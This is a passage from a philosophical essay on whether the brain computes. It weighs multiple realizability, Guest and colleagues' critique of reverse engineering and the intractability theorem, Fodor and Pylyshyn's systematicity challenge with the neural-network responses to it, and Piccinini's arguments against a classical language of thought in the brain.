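Lakatos's standard also answers part of the complaint about uneven treatment. It allows researchers to keep the core after a failure, provided their changes lead to new and successful predictions. This condition matters a great deal for neuroconnectionism because the programme is so flexible. Doerig and colleagues count almost any network that can test a hypothesis about the brain as part of the programme, even one trained directly on neural recordings. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro's 1988 warning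 that a single connectionist model can simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. A framework that can accommodate either of two outcomes equally well gains no support from the one that occurs.

Doerig and colleagues reply that a network's flexibility is easy to exaggerate. A network may have millions of weights, but researchers choose only its architecture and a modest number of training settings, and training on a task determines the weights. This reply is good for networks trained without brain data but weaker for those fitted to brain recordings.

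Even a progressive programme can have a false core. Newtonian mechanics made successful predictions for two centuries before physicists replaced it with general relativity. A good record is therefore a better reason to keep working within a programme than to believe its core. A further difficulty is that neuroconnectionism's core includes the assumption that the brain computes, so researchers working within the programme do not test that assumption.

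## Whether likeness to the brain matters if minds can run on other materials

People who cite brain-inspired systems in support of computationalism often say that silicon networks share human capacities, so the material of a mind matters little. They also say these networks are good models because their activity resembles activity in the cortex. These claims seem to conflict. If many different machines could carry out the same computation, it is unclear why a network should have to resemble the cortex. And if it must, the brain's material, or how that material is organised, may matter more than computationalists say.

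### What follows from multiple realizability

In the 1950s several philosophers identified types of mental state with types of brain state, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. Putnam objected in 1967 that an octopus can presumably be hungry, although its nervous system is very different from a mammal's. If so, hunger is not a single type of brain state. Fodor used this point in 1974 to defend psychology as a science in its own right, and many psychologists took it to mean that they did not need to study the brain.

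McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think this conflates two claims. Ontological autonomy is the claim that mental states are not identical with types of brain state, so psychologists have a subject matter of their own. Methodological autonomy is the claim that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They accept that multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible further premises, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

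Their example is chess. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so being wooden isn't what makes a piece a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore the material. But a spectator trying to work out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not provide it. Cognitive scientists are like the spectator because they also have to work out the rules.

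The brain can be evidence about the mind's computations even if those computations could run on something else. A machine may not need to resemble the cortex to think. But many computations would produce the same behaviour, so anyone who wants to know which of them the cortex performs has good reason to study the cortex itself.

It is unclear how much researchers can learn about the mind from the brain's physical details. A chess piece's shape is a good guide to its role because chess sets are designed to make the pieces easy to tell apart, but the brain wasn't designed to be easy to interpret. McGrath and Russin accept that neuroscience helps psychologists only if researchers can extract descriptions of function from the neural detail. Jonas and Kording's difficulty understanding a microprocessor shows how hard that can be, even with complete recordings.

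William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the same inference in 1999 but ran it backwards:

1. If mental states are multiply realized, neuroscience is irrelevant to psychology.
2. Neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal, for example about vision.
3. So mental states are not multiply realized.

McGrath and Russin accept the second premise but reject the first, for the reason the chess example gives. Bechtel and Mundale had also suggested that philosophers exaggerate how much brain states differ between species. Neuroscientists classify brain areas partly by what they do, so a monkey and a person may share a brain state even though their cells differ. McGrath and Russin reply that this argument does not extend to artificial networks. If part of a network counted as a prefrontal cortex merely because it did the same job, "prefrontal cortex" would name a job that many materials could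 do, which is what Putnam had said about mental states.

McGrath and Russin call deep networks the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities in a different material, but leave a conclusive demonstration to future work. Whether a network shares a human capacity depends partly on how finely one describes that capacity. People and ResNet-50 can both sort photographs of animals, but the metamers described earlier show that ResNet-50 does not label as dogs exactly the images in which people see a dog.

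The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro adds that two things count as different realizations of a kind only if they do the same job by different mechanisms. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so he counts them as one realization. A corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's folding corkscrew count as two, because their mechanisms differ. By this standard, a silicon network that worked on the brain's principles would be the same realization as the brain, and would show that the difference between silicon and tissue is unimportant for those principles. A network that got the same results on other principles would be a second realization, but researchers would learn little from it about how the brain gets those results.

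Piccinini's argument from medium flexibility requires a case like the aluminium corkscrew, where the material changes but the working principles stay the same. Likeness to the brain therefore matters a great deal for this argument, even though minds might run on other materials.

### The charge that neuroscientists treat the mind as a substance

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij accuse many neuroscientists of professing computationalism while testing their models in a way that makes sense only if the mind is not a computer. They criticize the use of reverse engineering, or working out how to make something by studying a finished example, which many researchers say is how they study the brain. They compare two historical cases in which people actually did it.

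In the first, Europeans copied porcelain. Chinese potters were making the best-known form of porcelain by the fourteenth century, and Europeans later bought huge amounts of it and tried to imitate it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Potters in Florence made a softer imitation in about 1575. The alchemist Johann Böttger made the first true European porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A Jesuit missionary in China sent home detailed descriptions of the Chinese process in 1712 and 1722.

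Guest and colleagues describe the task formally. The copier has a list of target properties, such as whiteness and translucency, and searches for ingredients and a method that yield a material with all of them. The search is enormous because 50 candidate ingredients allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, without counting differences in quantities or firing. Checking the result is comparatively easy. Each additional matching property is a reason for more confidence, and a near miss may mean that the right recipe is close.

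The other case is IBM's System/360 computer series, announced in 1964, in which every model could run the same programs. The Soviet Union wanted to use that software, and in 1967 it invited its allies to help copy the series. The first copy appeared in 1971. The copies ran IBM's programs, but their internal designs often differed from IBM's. One of them, the ES-1040, could queue up to six instructions and had a combination of features that no single IBM model had. Guest and colleagues define a copy as successful if it runs every program that the original runs and produces the same output for every input.

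| | Porcelain | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy must share | The material's properties | The output of every program |
| Possible solutions | Very few | Infinitely many |
| How copiers check | Compare properties | Run programs and apply the principles of computing |
| Time taken | Centuries | A few years |

Physical resemblance is a poor test of whether one computer copies another. Two identical laptops may share nothing on their screens or in their memories if one is playing a film while someone writes software on the other. A laptop can also play the same film as a single-board computer with very different hardware. Guest and colleagues add, based on a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice, that no general procedure can determine whether any two computers are functionally equivalent.

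Their charge then runs as follows:

1. If the mind is a computer, infinitely many physically different systems could perform its computations.
2. Similar structure and correlated activity are therefore no guide to whether a model performs those computations.
3. Many neuroscientists who call the mind a computer judge their models by structure and correlation.
4. So they treat the mind as a substance in practice, which contradicts their computationalism.

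One of their examples is a 2019 paper in which Jonas Kubilius and colleagues ask for models with correct outputs and "internals that match the brain's anatomical and functional constraints". Guest and colleagues do not recommend copying the mind as one would copy a computer either. The engineers who copied the System/360 had licences, published documents and industrial spies, but nobody designed the brain, so there are no plans to work from. They think researchers should first state a theory of a cognitive capacity and then build models of that theory, without assuming that the models recreate the capacity itself.

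### Testing the charge against architecture

Whether the charge succeeds depends on what makes two computations the same. Suppose one device multiplies 23 by 14 by adding up fourteen 23s, and another adds the partial products 92 and 230. If we individuate computations by the function computed, the two devices perform the same computation and the difference inside them is irrelevant, but if we individuate computations by algorithm or architecture, the devices perform different ones. Piccinini has good reason to care about the difference, because he counts architecture among the levels that an explanation has to cover.

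A researcher could tell these devices apart by recording their internal activity. Partway through, the first holds 46, then 69, then 92, while the second holds 92 and then 230. The first also takes about twice as long to multiply by 28 as by 14, whereas the second takes roughly the same time for both because each number has two digits. The researcher could then compare the timing and internal activity of a third, unknown device with these and make a good guess about how it worked. This would work whether the device was brass or silicon, and it would not require treating multiplication as a substance.

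So the second step of the charge is too strong. Neuroscientists also routinely give the brain and the model the same input, a control the laptop example lacks. With the same film playing, two identical laptops would show the same pictures.

Different algorithms can produce correlated activity, and the activity of two devices running the same algorithm might correlate poorly if one stored its partial products in a scrambled code. Correlation is therefore fallible evidence about an architecture and a bad definition of success. The criticism does apply to researchers who think a better model of the brain is simply one with a higher benchmark score, and some of the passages that Guest and colleagues quote come close to that view.

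Their own example involves more likeness than the table suggests. They quote the computer scientist Seymour Goodman, who wrote in 1979 that the Soviet copies had the same "architecture, instruction set, and data channel interfaces" as IBM's machines. This does not refute Guest and colleagues, who could fairly say that the copies shared functional features. IBM's engineers used "architecture" for the machine as a programmer sees it and left the choice of circuits open, while Piccinini means the organised components that do the computing.

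But it does show that functional equivalence comes in degrees. A pocket calculator multiplies numbers with the same results as a System/360, but it is not a copy because it cannot run the System/360's programs. A network that matches people only in how it labels photographs is similarly limited. The Soviet engineers could test for a closer match by running IBM's software. Cognitive scientists have no library of programs for the brain, so they compare errors, reaction times and neural activity instead.

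Guest and colleagues also object that artificial networks run on ordinary computers, whose physical organisation is nothing like a brain's. They argue that this should trouble anyone who cares about structure. It would be a problem for someone who thought the hardware had to match, but most researchers claim a likeness only at one of the higher levels described earlier.

That also partly answers the worry that requiring likeness to the brain concedes too much to biology. Computationalists have always held that organisation matters, so they can require the right architecture while allowing different materials. The machine that swaps 0s and 1s, for example, can work with ink or voltages, but it needs something that reads a symbol and something that changes it.

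The line between function and material is less clear at finer levels of description. Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that a function restricts which materials can perform it, so multiple realization looks less likely the more neuroscientists learn about what neurons do. If a neuron contributes to thinking only by firing at certain rates, many devices could replace it. If it also contributes by responding to hormones and to chemical signals from surrounding cells, within the right fraction of a second, perhaps only something very like a neuron could replace it. A computationalist can reply that some of these responses keep the cell alive and play no part in thinking, but this claim needs evidence for each response.

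### Makeism

Guest and colleagues classify reverse engineering as a form of makeism, a term they take from a 2024 paper by van Rooij, Guest and others. A makeist takes computationalism to imply at least one of these claims:

- people can rebuild cognition in a computing machine;
- rebuilding cognition explains it;
- explaining cognition requires rebuilding it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske titled a 1994 article *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. That claim is hard to defend as a general rule, since astronomers worked out why stars shine without making one. The claim that rebuilding something explains it is also hard to defend, because engineers have trained language models with remarkable abilities and are still trying to find out how the models work.

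Building models can be useful even if both claims are false. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas argued in 2018 that only simulation reveals what proposed mechanisms do when they interact, and whether they can produce the cognitive function in question. A theory that sounds complete in words may turn out to lack a step when someone tries to run it. This is a reason to build models of theories, which Guest and colleagues also favour. The disagreement begins with Kriegeskorte and Douglas's further claim that anyone who fully understood such a mechanism should be able to engineer it.

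The claim that people can rebuild cognition matters most for computationalism, because the argument from AI's success starts from a similar claim. If the brain computes, a machine that did the same seems possible in principle, but engineers may not be able to build one with the time and money they have. A computationalist who drops the claim need not worry when AI projects fail. Successes can still count for computationalism, even if they were unlikely on any view. A success with a probability of 0.05 under computationalism and 0.01 under its rivals would raise confidence from 0.60 to 0.88, just as the earlier example with 0.5 and 0.1 did.

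### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues also offered a proof in the 2024 paper that nobody can feasibly rebuild human-like cognition by machine learning. They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions. She can sample freely from error-free examples of situations and what people do in them, and she may use any learning method at all. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that meets a low standard:

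probability of a human-like response ≥ probability by guessing + ε

Here ε is a small margin. If two of ten possible responses to a situation are human-like, guessing succeeds with probability 0.2, and the program has to do only slightly better.

According to the theorem, no method can do this in a feasible amount of time. Computer scientists usually call a method feasible, or tractable, if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a situation is described in only 60 binary digits, a feasible method that takes n² steps, where n is the number of digits, needs 3,600 steps, while an infeasible one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion.

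The proof relies on another problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Examples come from a source that either a short program can predict perfectly or no short program can predict noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could train a program on the examples and test it on new ones. The source would be predictable if the program beat chance and unpredictable if it did not. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, and with it every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

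Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The theorem concerns methods that must cope with any source, including those constructed to be difficult, but human behaviour is a much more specific source. Similarly, a thief who has no quick way to open every combination lock may still quickly open one set to 0000. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and allowing for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much easier to learn than others.

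This is a strong objection. The same kind of proof would apply to photographs if their labels could follow any rule that a short program can compute, yet networks have learned to label photographs. Children also learn to behave like people from a fairly modest number of examples, which is another reason to doubt that human behaviour is among the hardest sources to learn. Defenders of the theorem can answer that children start with whatever evolution gave them, which the engineer does not have. But a theorem about arbitrary sources does not establish how hard it would be for her to find a good enough starting point for learning human behaviour.

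Language models predict what people write far better than chance. This suggests that a large part of human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst case, but it does not refute the theorem, which concerns how the time required grows as situations become more complex. No finite set of successes can settle that. Van Rooij and colleagues describe any AI systems built in the near future as "decoys" at best, but the theorem supports this description only if it applies to people, which is disputed.

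A similar gap weakens the appeal to Rice's theorem. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but programmers can still prove that some particular pairs are.

*Modern Alchemy* uses the intractability result against makeism. If understanding the mind required making one, and nobody could feasibly make one, then nobody would ever understand the mind. This argument fails without the theorem, but the other objections to makeism remain. Computationalism is unaffected whether or not the theorem holds. Van Rooij and colleagues regard the idea that cognition is computation as a useful tool for building theories, but they reject the inference from it to the prospect of building a mind.

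### Capable AI that owes little to neuroscience

Most leading AI systems are not detailed copies of the cortex. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes that the machinery and operating principles behind AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little". He analysed citations between the two fields and found a growing but narrow connection. AI mostly gives neuroscientists tools, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, also notes that many modern advances in AI have no clear parallel in biological computing.

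Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* page read the citations differently. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and the other that the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers is itself a sign of substantial influence. Citations can understate or overstate that influence. An engineer who uses a convolutional network need not cite Hubel and Wiesel, and one who mentions the brain in an introduction may have designed the system before drawing the comparison.

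The transformer, the design behind most large language models, resembles the brain only slightly. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. To process a fragment of text, such a model calculates how relevant each earlier fragment is and adds up information from each in proportion to its relevance. Engineers call this calculation "attention", but they did not copy it from a circuit in the brain. Like the brain, a transformer has units that add up weighted inputs, which is an old idea, and it learns by changing the weights.

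Calling such a system "brain-inspired" therefore conveys very little. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, points out that the phrase could refer to computations in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, or in V1, which processes simple visual features. These are very different, so a claim of likeness needs to specify which it means.

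A system does not need to resemble the brain to show that computation can produce a given capacity. A program that proves a theorem shows that computation is enough to prove it, however the program works. But unlikeness to the brain is a serious weakness in evidence about how the brain produces that capacity, and it gets worse as more designs succeed. If only one kind of design could hold a conversation, a machine that held one would have the same kind of design as the brain, assuming that the brain computes. If five very different designs could do it and nothing else favoured any of them, each would have only a one in five chance of being the brain's.

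The same variety also gives the generic thesis some support. If many kinds of computing system can acquire a capacity, evolution had many computational routes to it and could more easily have found one. This support is weaker if those routes were not open to evolution. Language models, for example, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, using a learning rule that brains may not be able to use.

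Language models also resemble the brain in some ways that their designers did not build in, and, as explained earlier, such likenesses are better evidence than copied ones. McGrath and Russin cite 2020 work in which Christopher Manning and colleagues reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from a language model's internal activity, although nobody had programmed the model with grammar. Text models also predict activity in the brain's language regions, which the models' designers were not trying to imitate.

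But people wrote the text that these models learn from, which may be partly why the models resemble human brains. They are therefore not an independent case of a machine arriving at the brain's solution. This is less of a problem for networks that learn from video of the natural world, though people usually chose what to film.

The leading AI systems are all neural networks of some kind, but this is weaker evidence for the brain's way of doing things than it looks, because their dominance may owe something to the available chips. Manufacturers developed graphics processors to draw images, but these chips also quickly calculate the large numbers of weighted sums that neural networks need. Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that research ideas in AI often win because they suit existing hardware and software, which she called the "hardware lottery".

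McGrath and Russin consider a more radical possibility, that psychologists who theorise without looking at brains or networks may be bound to fail. It extends a 2019 argument by Richard Sutton, whose learning algorithm featured in the work on dopamine, that AI methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat those which build in researchers' ideas about thinking. McGrath and Russin treat the extension to explaining the mind as speculation, because a simplified theory might be useless to an engineer but still explain the mind. Sutton's argument also raises a doubt about brain-inspired design, since copying a finding about the cortex is another way of building in researchers' ideas.

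Neuroscience may still contribute more to AI. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discusses how the two fields diverged and where they might still meet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that engineers could learn how to improve AI from the brain's great variety of cells and the complexity of its networks.

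Improvements from copying the brain would be useful evidence if engineers tested them carefully. Suppose someone added a feature of the cortex to a network only because brains have it, and the network then learned faster than others of the same size with the same training. That would be a reason to think the feature does a similar job in the brain and can do it without neural tissue.

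## Which version of computationalism neural networks favour

The success of neural networks favours neural computationalism over the classical version only if the networks succeed without classical symbols, which combine like the words of a sentence. Engineers do not build such symbols into ordinary neural networks, yet some of these networks now write essays and computer programs. Either language and reasoning do not require the symbols, or the networks acquire them in training, in which case their success supports the classical version.

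### The dilemma of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of their day could not explain three features of thought. They illustrated these features with sentences because they assumed that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses.

- Productivity is the capacity to understand, in principle, endlessly many sentences. Someone who understands "this is the cat that ate the rat" can also understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and could go on adding animals.
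- Systematicity means that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".
- Compositionality means that the parts of an expression and their arrangement determine what it means. A brown cow is brown and is a cow, because both words keep their usual meanings. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception.

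Productivity is the easiest of the three to dispute, because nobody understands more than a finite number of sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people struggle even with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory for such failures, but they based their main argument on systematicity, which does not depend on people's capacities being unlimited.

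Someone who learned English from a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. The classical explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who can think one can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals to be systematic too. If an animal can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, it should be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

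In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, a unit or group of units stood for a whole thought. A designer might label a unit "John loves the girl", but only the label has parts. Such a network could easily have that unit and lack one for "the girl loves John". The designer could add the missing unit, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what would make every naturally occurring mind systematic. The only mechanism they knew of that would do this was a classical one.

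*Systematicity redux* gives a compact version of the resulting dilemma:

1. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of how the mind is organised.
2. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn used the VAX, a computer of the time, to illustrate implementation. Its circuits form a network of threshold-like elements that pass signals, but at the level where it handles data, it is a conventional machine that operates on symbols. They did not object to neural networks as theories of how the brain implements symbols, but they thought such theories would not change the classical account of thinking.

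Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations. The way Spaun represents lists is a more recent example. Its representations of 2, 4, 6 and 6, 4, 2 combine the same elements in different orders, but they are noisy blends, not strings of symbols. A network like this has structure without being classical. If it were also systematic, it would escape the dilemma.

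### Teaching a network to recombine

A network that gives the right answers may have memorised them. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed for human speakers. Imagine a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which form 100 sentences such as "Ann runs". One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences, so testing them on those would not reveal the difference. But if both learn a sentence with a new name, "Zoe runs", only the first can understand "Zoe sings". Machine-learning researchers do much the same when they train a network on some combinations and test it on others.

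Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer on a stream of artificial tasks, as Millière (2024) explains in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. In each task, an underlying grammar determined which sequence of outputs each instruction called for. Suppose "mip" calls for a green dot, "tal" for a blue dot and "mip vo" for two green dots. A learner who has worked out what "vo" does will respond to "tal vo" with two blue dots, even without having seen that instruction before. This training is a form of metalearning, because practice on many tasks makes the network better at working out a new one from a few examples.

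In a controlled experiment, the trained network was about as accurate as people and made similar errors. It also matched or beat the best earlier results on standard tests of systematic generalisation. Nobody had given it explicit rules for combining instructions.

This result makes the first horn much harder to defend. It also suggests that minds could become systematic through experience that rewards recombining what they have learned. But Lake and Baroni designed their training for this purpose, and children have no such curriculum. Russin and colleagues suggest that a special curriculum may be unnecessary, because training a language model on ordinary text can work as a kind of metalearning. Millière also cites a 2023 study in which Murty and colleagues used a standard training method but continued long after their networks had mastered the training examples. The networks' internal computations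 became more tree-like, similar to the grammatical structure of a sentence, and the networks got better at applying hierarchical rules to new material.

A classical theorist can still object that a classical architecture guarantees systematicity, whereas a network might not learn it. The guarantee is an advantage only if people are as systematic as it implies. Some connectionists argue that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and that networks shouldn't have to be more systematic than people.

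### Mechanisms that resemble symbols

Passing these tests does not rule out the second horn, because a network might pass as a result of training having produced symbols inside it. To find out whether it has, researchers look for variable binding, a mechanism that connects a role, such as the one who loves, with whatever fills it, such as John. In a classical system each role has its own memory slot, and what is in one slot does not affect the others.

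According to Millière, trained networks acquire a "fuzzy" mechanism for variable binding, which keeps roles and fillers apart only to some degree. In a simplified example, a network represents John as 1 and the girl as −1, and one tenth of the value in the "loved" role leaks into the "lover" role. The value in the "lover" role is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for "John loves the girl" and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for "John loves John". In a classical system both values would be 1, because John is the same symbol in both sentences.

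Other mechanisms in language models also resemble symbolic rules because they work on many different contents. "Induction heads", for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment of text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again, whether the text is names, code or nonsense words. The pattern of activity for producing opposites that Serre and Pavlick described in 2025 also works for many words. But a rule defined over symbols should apply equally well to every symbol of the right type, whereas a pattern of activity may work better for some words than for others.

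Language models also reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible, as people do. A purely formal rule would work equally well whatever the content. The finding does not refute the classical version, since a classical theorist could answer that people have formal rules but their other beliefs interfere. However, it is easier to explain if the mechanism was never purely formal.

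Millière concludes that modern networks have representations with real parts, but that these parts do not combine in the classical way. A classical theorist could still call this a language of thought, but the language of thought hypothesis would then lose much of its content, because Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed far more than that thoughts have parts.

### Six properties of language-like thought

The strongest recent defence of a language of thought, *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022), relies mostly on experiments with people and animals. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that make a mental format language-like. They do not require a format to have all six, and they accept that the mind may also use images, associations and architectures like those of deep networks. They argue that the six properties tend to occur together, which would be surprising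 unless the mind had a language of thought.

Piccinini replies that a system could have all six properties, at least as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define them, without representing anything in a language-like way. The last column gives his counterexamples.

| Property | Example | What could have it without being language-like |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest | A picture composed of separate pictograms |
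| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or someone loves him | A system that performs the same operation whatever its input represents |
| Predicate–argument structure | "Mary is tall" applies a predicate to Mary and is true or false | A system that ties a representation of a property to a representation of an object |
| Logical operators | Separate symbols stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | A simple network that performs logical operations without symbols for them |
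| Inferential promiscuity | A thought can feed automatically into inferences, without the help of natural language | Any format that a system uses in inference |
| Abstract content | A symbol stands for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour | An artificial network that represents abstract categories |

In a 2016 study of concept learning, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented concepts such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models that judged new objects by their similarity to earlier examples matched people's answers poorly. Models with built-in symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if" matched them better, and adding symbols for "all" and "some" improved the match further.

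Other evidence comes from perception. People remembering several objects sometimes attribute one object's feature to another, and they may forget a book's colour but remember whether it was open. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that the visual system represents objects and their features as separate parts that it can recombine. They also cite experiments in which a reward is hidden in one of two cups. When people and some animals see that one cup is empty, they choose the other without looking inside, as if reasoning "A or B; not A; so B".

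Piccinini accepts that the cup experiments reveal something equivalent to logical inference. But the exclusive-or network described earlier also performs a logical operation, and it has no symbol for "or". The memory experiments show that the visual system can attach features to objects and detach them, which does not require anything like a sentence. He grants that some other evidence suggests language-like representations, but none of it shows that they are digital.

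This dispute is partly about what "language-like" means. For Piccinini, a format is language-like only if its parts work as subjects and predicates and combine into simple and then complex sentences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues see no need to quibble over the analogy with natural language once a format has most of the six properties. On digital code, Piccinini has the stronger argument, because a graded code and a digital one could produce the same choices between cups.

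Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' argument from clustering is harder to answer, because showing that each property can occur without a language of thought does not explain why the six occur together. They suggest that evolution would have favoured the combination because each property makes abstract thinking more powerful. The same selection pressure could produce the whole cluster in a brain that computes with graded signals.

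In a commentary on the article, Hartshorne and his co-authors agreed that the mind has language-like representations, but argued that nobody can understand them in isolation from the rest of the mind.

### What a classical brain would need

Piccinini's own case against the classical version rests on evidence about the brain's architecture. He distinguishes three versions of the classical language of thought, each of which demands more than the one before:

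- The weak version requires a digital code. The brain would need digits of finitely many types and a definite order in which to string them together.
- The moderate version also requires digital processors with a separate memory. The brain would need some way to keep track of where each item is stored and to fetch it.
- The strong version also requires stored programs. The brain would need components that decode instructions and keep track of which comes next.

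Even the weak version conflicts with the graded nature of spike trains. No clock synchronises neurons, so their spikes do not form a string of digits. In the 1990s some researchers looked for precise, recurring groups of three or four spikes that might have served as a code, but the ones they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

Piccinini argues against the moderate and strong versions on the grounds that the brain has nothing like a digital memory. A computer's memory can hold any data and is separate from the processor. A population of neurons uses the same connections to process information, store it and learn from it at the same time, and it can store only the kind of information it specialises in.

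The most plausible place for a digital memory may be inside the cell. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has suggested that neurons store symbols in molecules such as RNA, which consists of discrete units. In 2018 researchers gave untrained sea slugs a simple form of memory by transferring RNA from trained ones. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that operations similar to those in cells could in principle make RNA a universal digital computer. Piccinini replies that nobody has evidence that cells use RNA this way. RNA might instead store information about which connections a neuron should make. Even if neurons did contain digital computers, they would have to convert the results into spike trains before those results could affect thought or behaviour.

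Whether such findings count against computationalism itself depends on how computation is defined. Fodor told Piccinini in 2005 that neural processes did seem to be non-digital, and concluded that they were not computations. If all computation were digital, evidence against a digital code would be evidence that the brain does not compute. On Piccinini's broader definition, the same evidence counts only against classical computationalism, and his argument from medium flexibility still supports the neural version.

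Piccinini keeps a "nonclassical" version of the language of thought, in which some neural representations share some of the structure of natural language but the brain encodes and processes them in its usual graded way. His evidence includes brain activity that reflects the structure of sentences people hear or produce, and the inner speech many people notice when they think. He also argues that thoughts expressible in language can involve grammatical distinctions, such as "was" versus "is", that have no known counterpart outside language. This version needs no separate mental language and may cover only the thinking that supports or depends on natural language.

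He also cites large language models, which handle language far better than symbolic systems did. Between input and output, they work on long series of graded numbers instead of applying rules to symbols. But their inputs and outputs are digital, because they are fragments of text from a fixed list. Piccinini himself places networks with digital inputs and outputs but non-digital steps in between in a grey area between classical and nonclassical systems. Language models therefore show that a system can process language without classical rules, but not that it can do so without any digital code.

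A language model's performance weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that only a classical system could be systematic, though it does not show what architecture the brain has. Without that argument, anyone arguing that the brain is classical needs evidence from the brain itself.

### What would rescue the classical version

The classical version could still be correct even if everything Piccinini says about spikes is true, provided the brain's networks implemented symbols. Facts about spikes would then be like facts about the voltages in a computer, which vary continuously even though the computer is digital. Two readers of Piccinini's essay raised this objection, suggesting that large populations of noisy, graded neurons might behave like a machine that manipulates discrete symbols. One of them called this a "virtual machine".

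Piccinini answers that a virtual machine, as engineers use the term, is a program in a digital computer's memory. He concludes that the objection assumes the brain has a digital computer's architecture, which is the point in dispute. But the objection requires only that the combined states of groups of neurons work as symbols. In 2020 Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues described an idealised model in which groups of spiking neurons could in principle carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

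Piccinini's better answer is that graded parts need a great deal of organisation to produce digital behaviour. Engineers use precise wiring, clocks and control circuits, and nobody has found anything comparable in the brain. The activity of whole populations of neurons also seems to be graded. Another reader replied that neuroscientists might have missed a classical architecture, since Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find the one in a microprocessor. Piccinini points out that another group worked out that chip's organisation with finer methods. Still, his case is weaker for populations than for single neurons because it relies more on what researchers have not found.

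To show that a network implements symbols, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

1. The same internal state stands for John in every sentence and every role.
2. Later stages of the network ignore small variations in that state. In the example above, they would treat 0.9 and 1.1 exactly alike, and respond differently only when the value came close to that for the girl.
3. If an experimenter replaces the state for John with the state for Mary, the network goes on exactly as if the sentence had been about Mary.
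4. The symbolic description predicts the network's errors as well as its successes, apart from random noise.

The second and fourth conditions matter most for telling a classical system from one that only approximates it. If the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 affects what the network does next, a symbolic description leaves out part of the computation. The fuzzy binding that Millière describes suggests that current networks do not fully meet even the first condition.

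Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that a classical machine needs explicit symbols for its data, but that its rules can be part of its wiring. A system could therefore be classical even if researchers found no stored grammar in it.

A network that met all four conditions would show that training can produce a classical system, which would make the classical version a more serious hypothesis about the brain. Experimenters would then have to look for the same signs in neural recordings. The best people to start with might be those following memorised instructions step by step, as in mental arithmetic. Piccinini allows that under such special conditions, some neural systems may come close to digital computation at a coarse level.

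## Biological features that the models leave out

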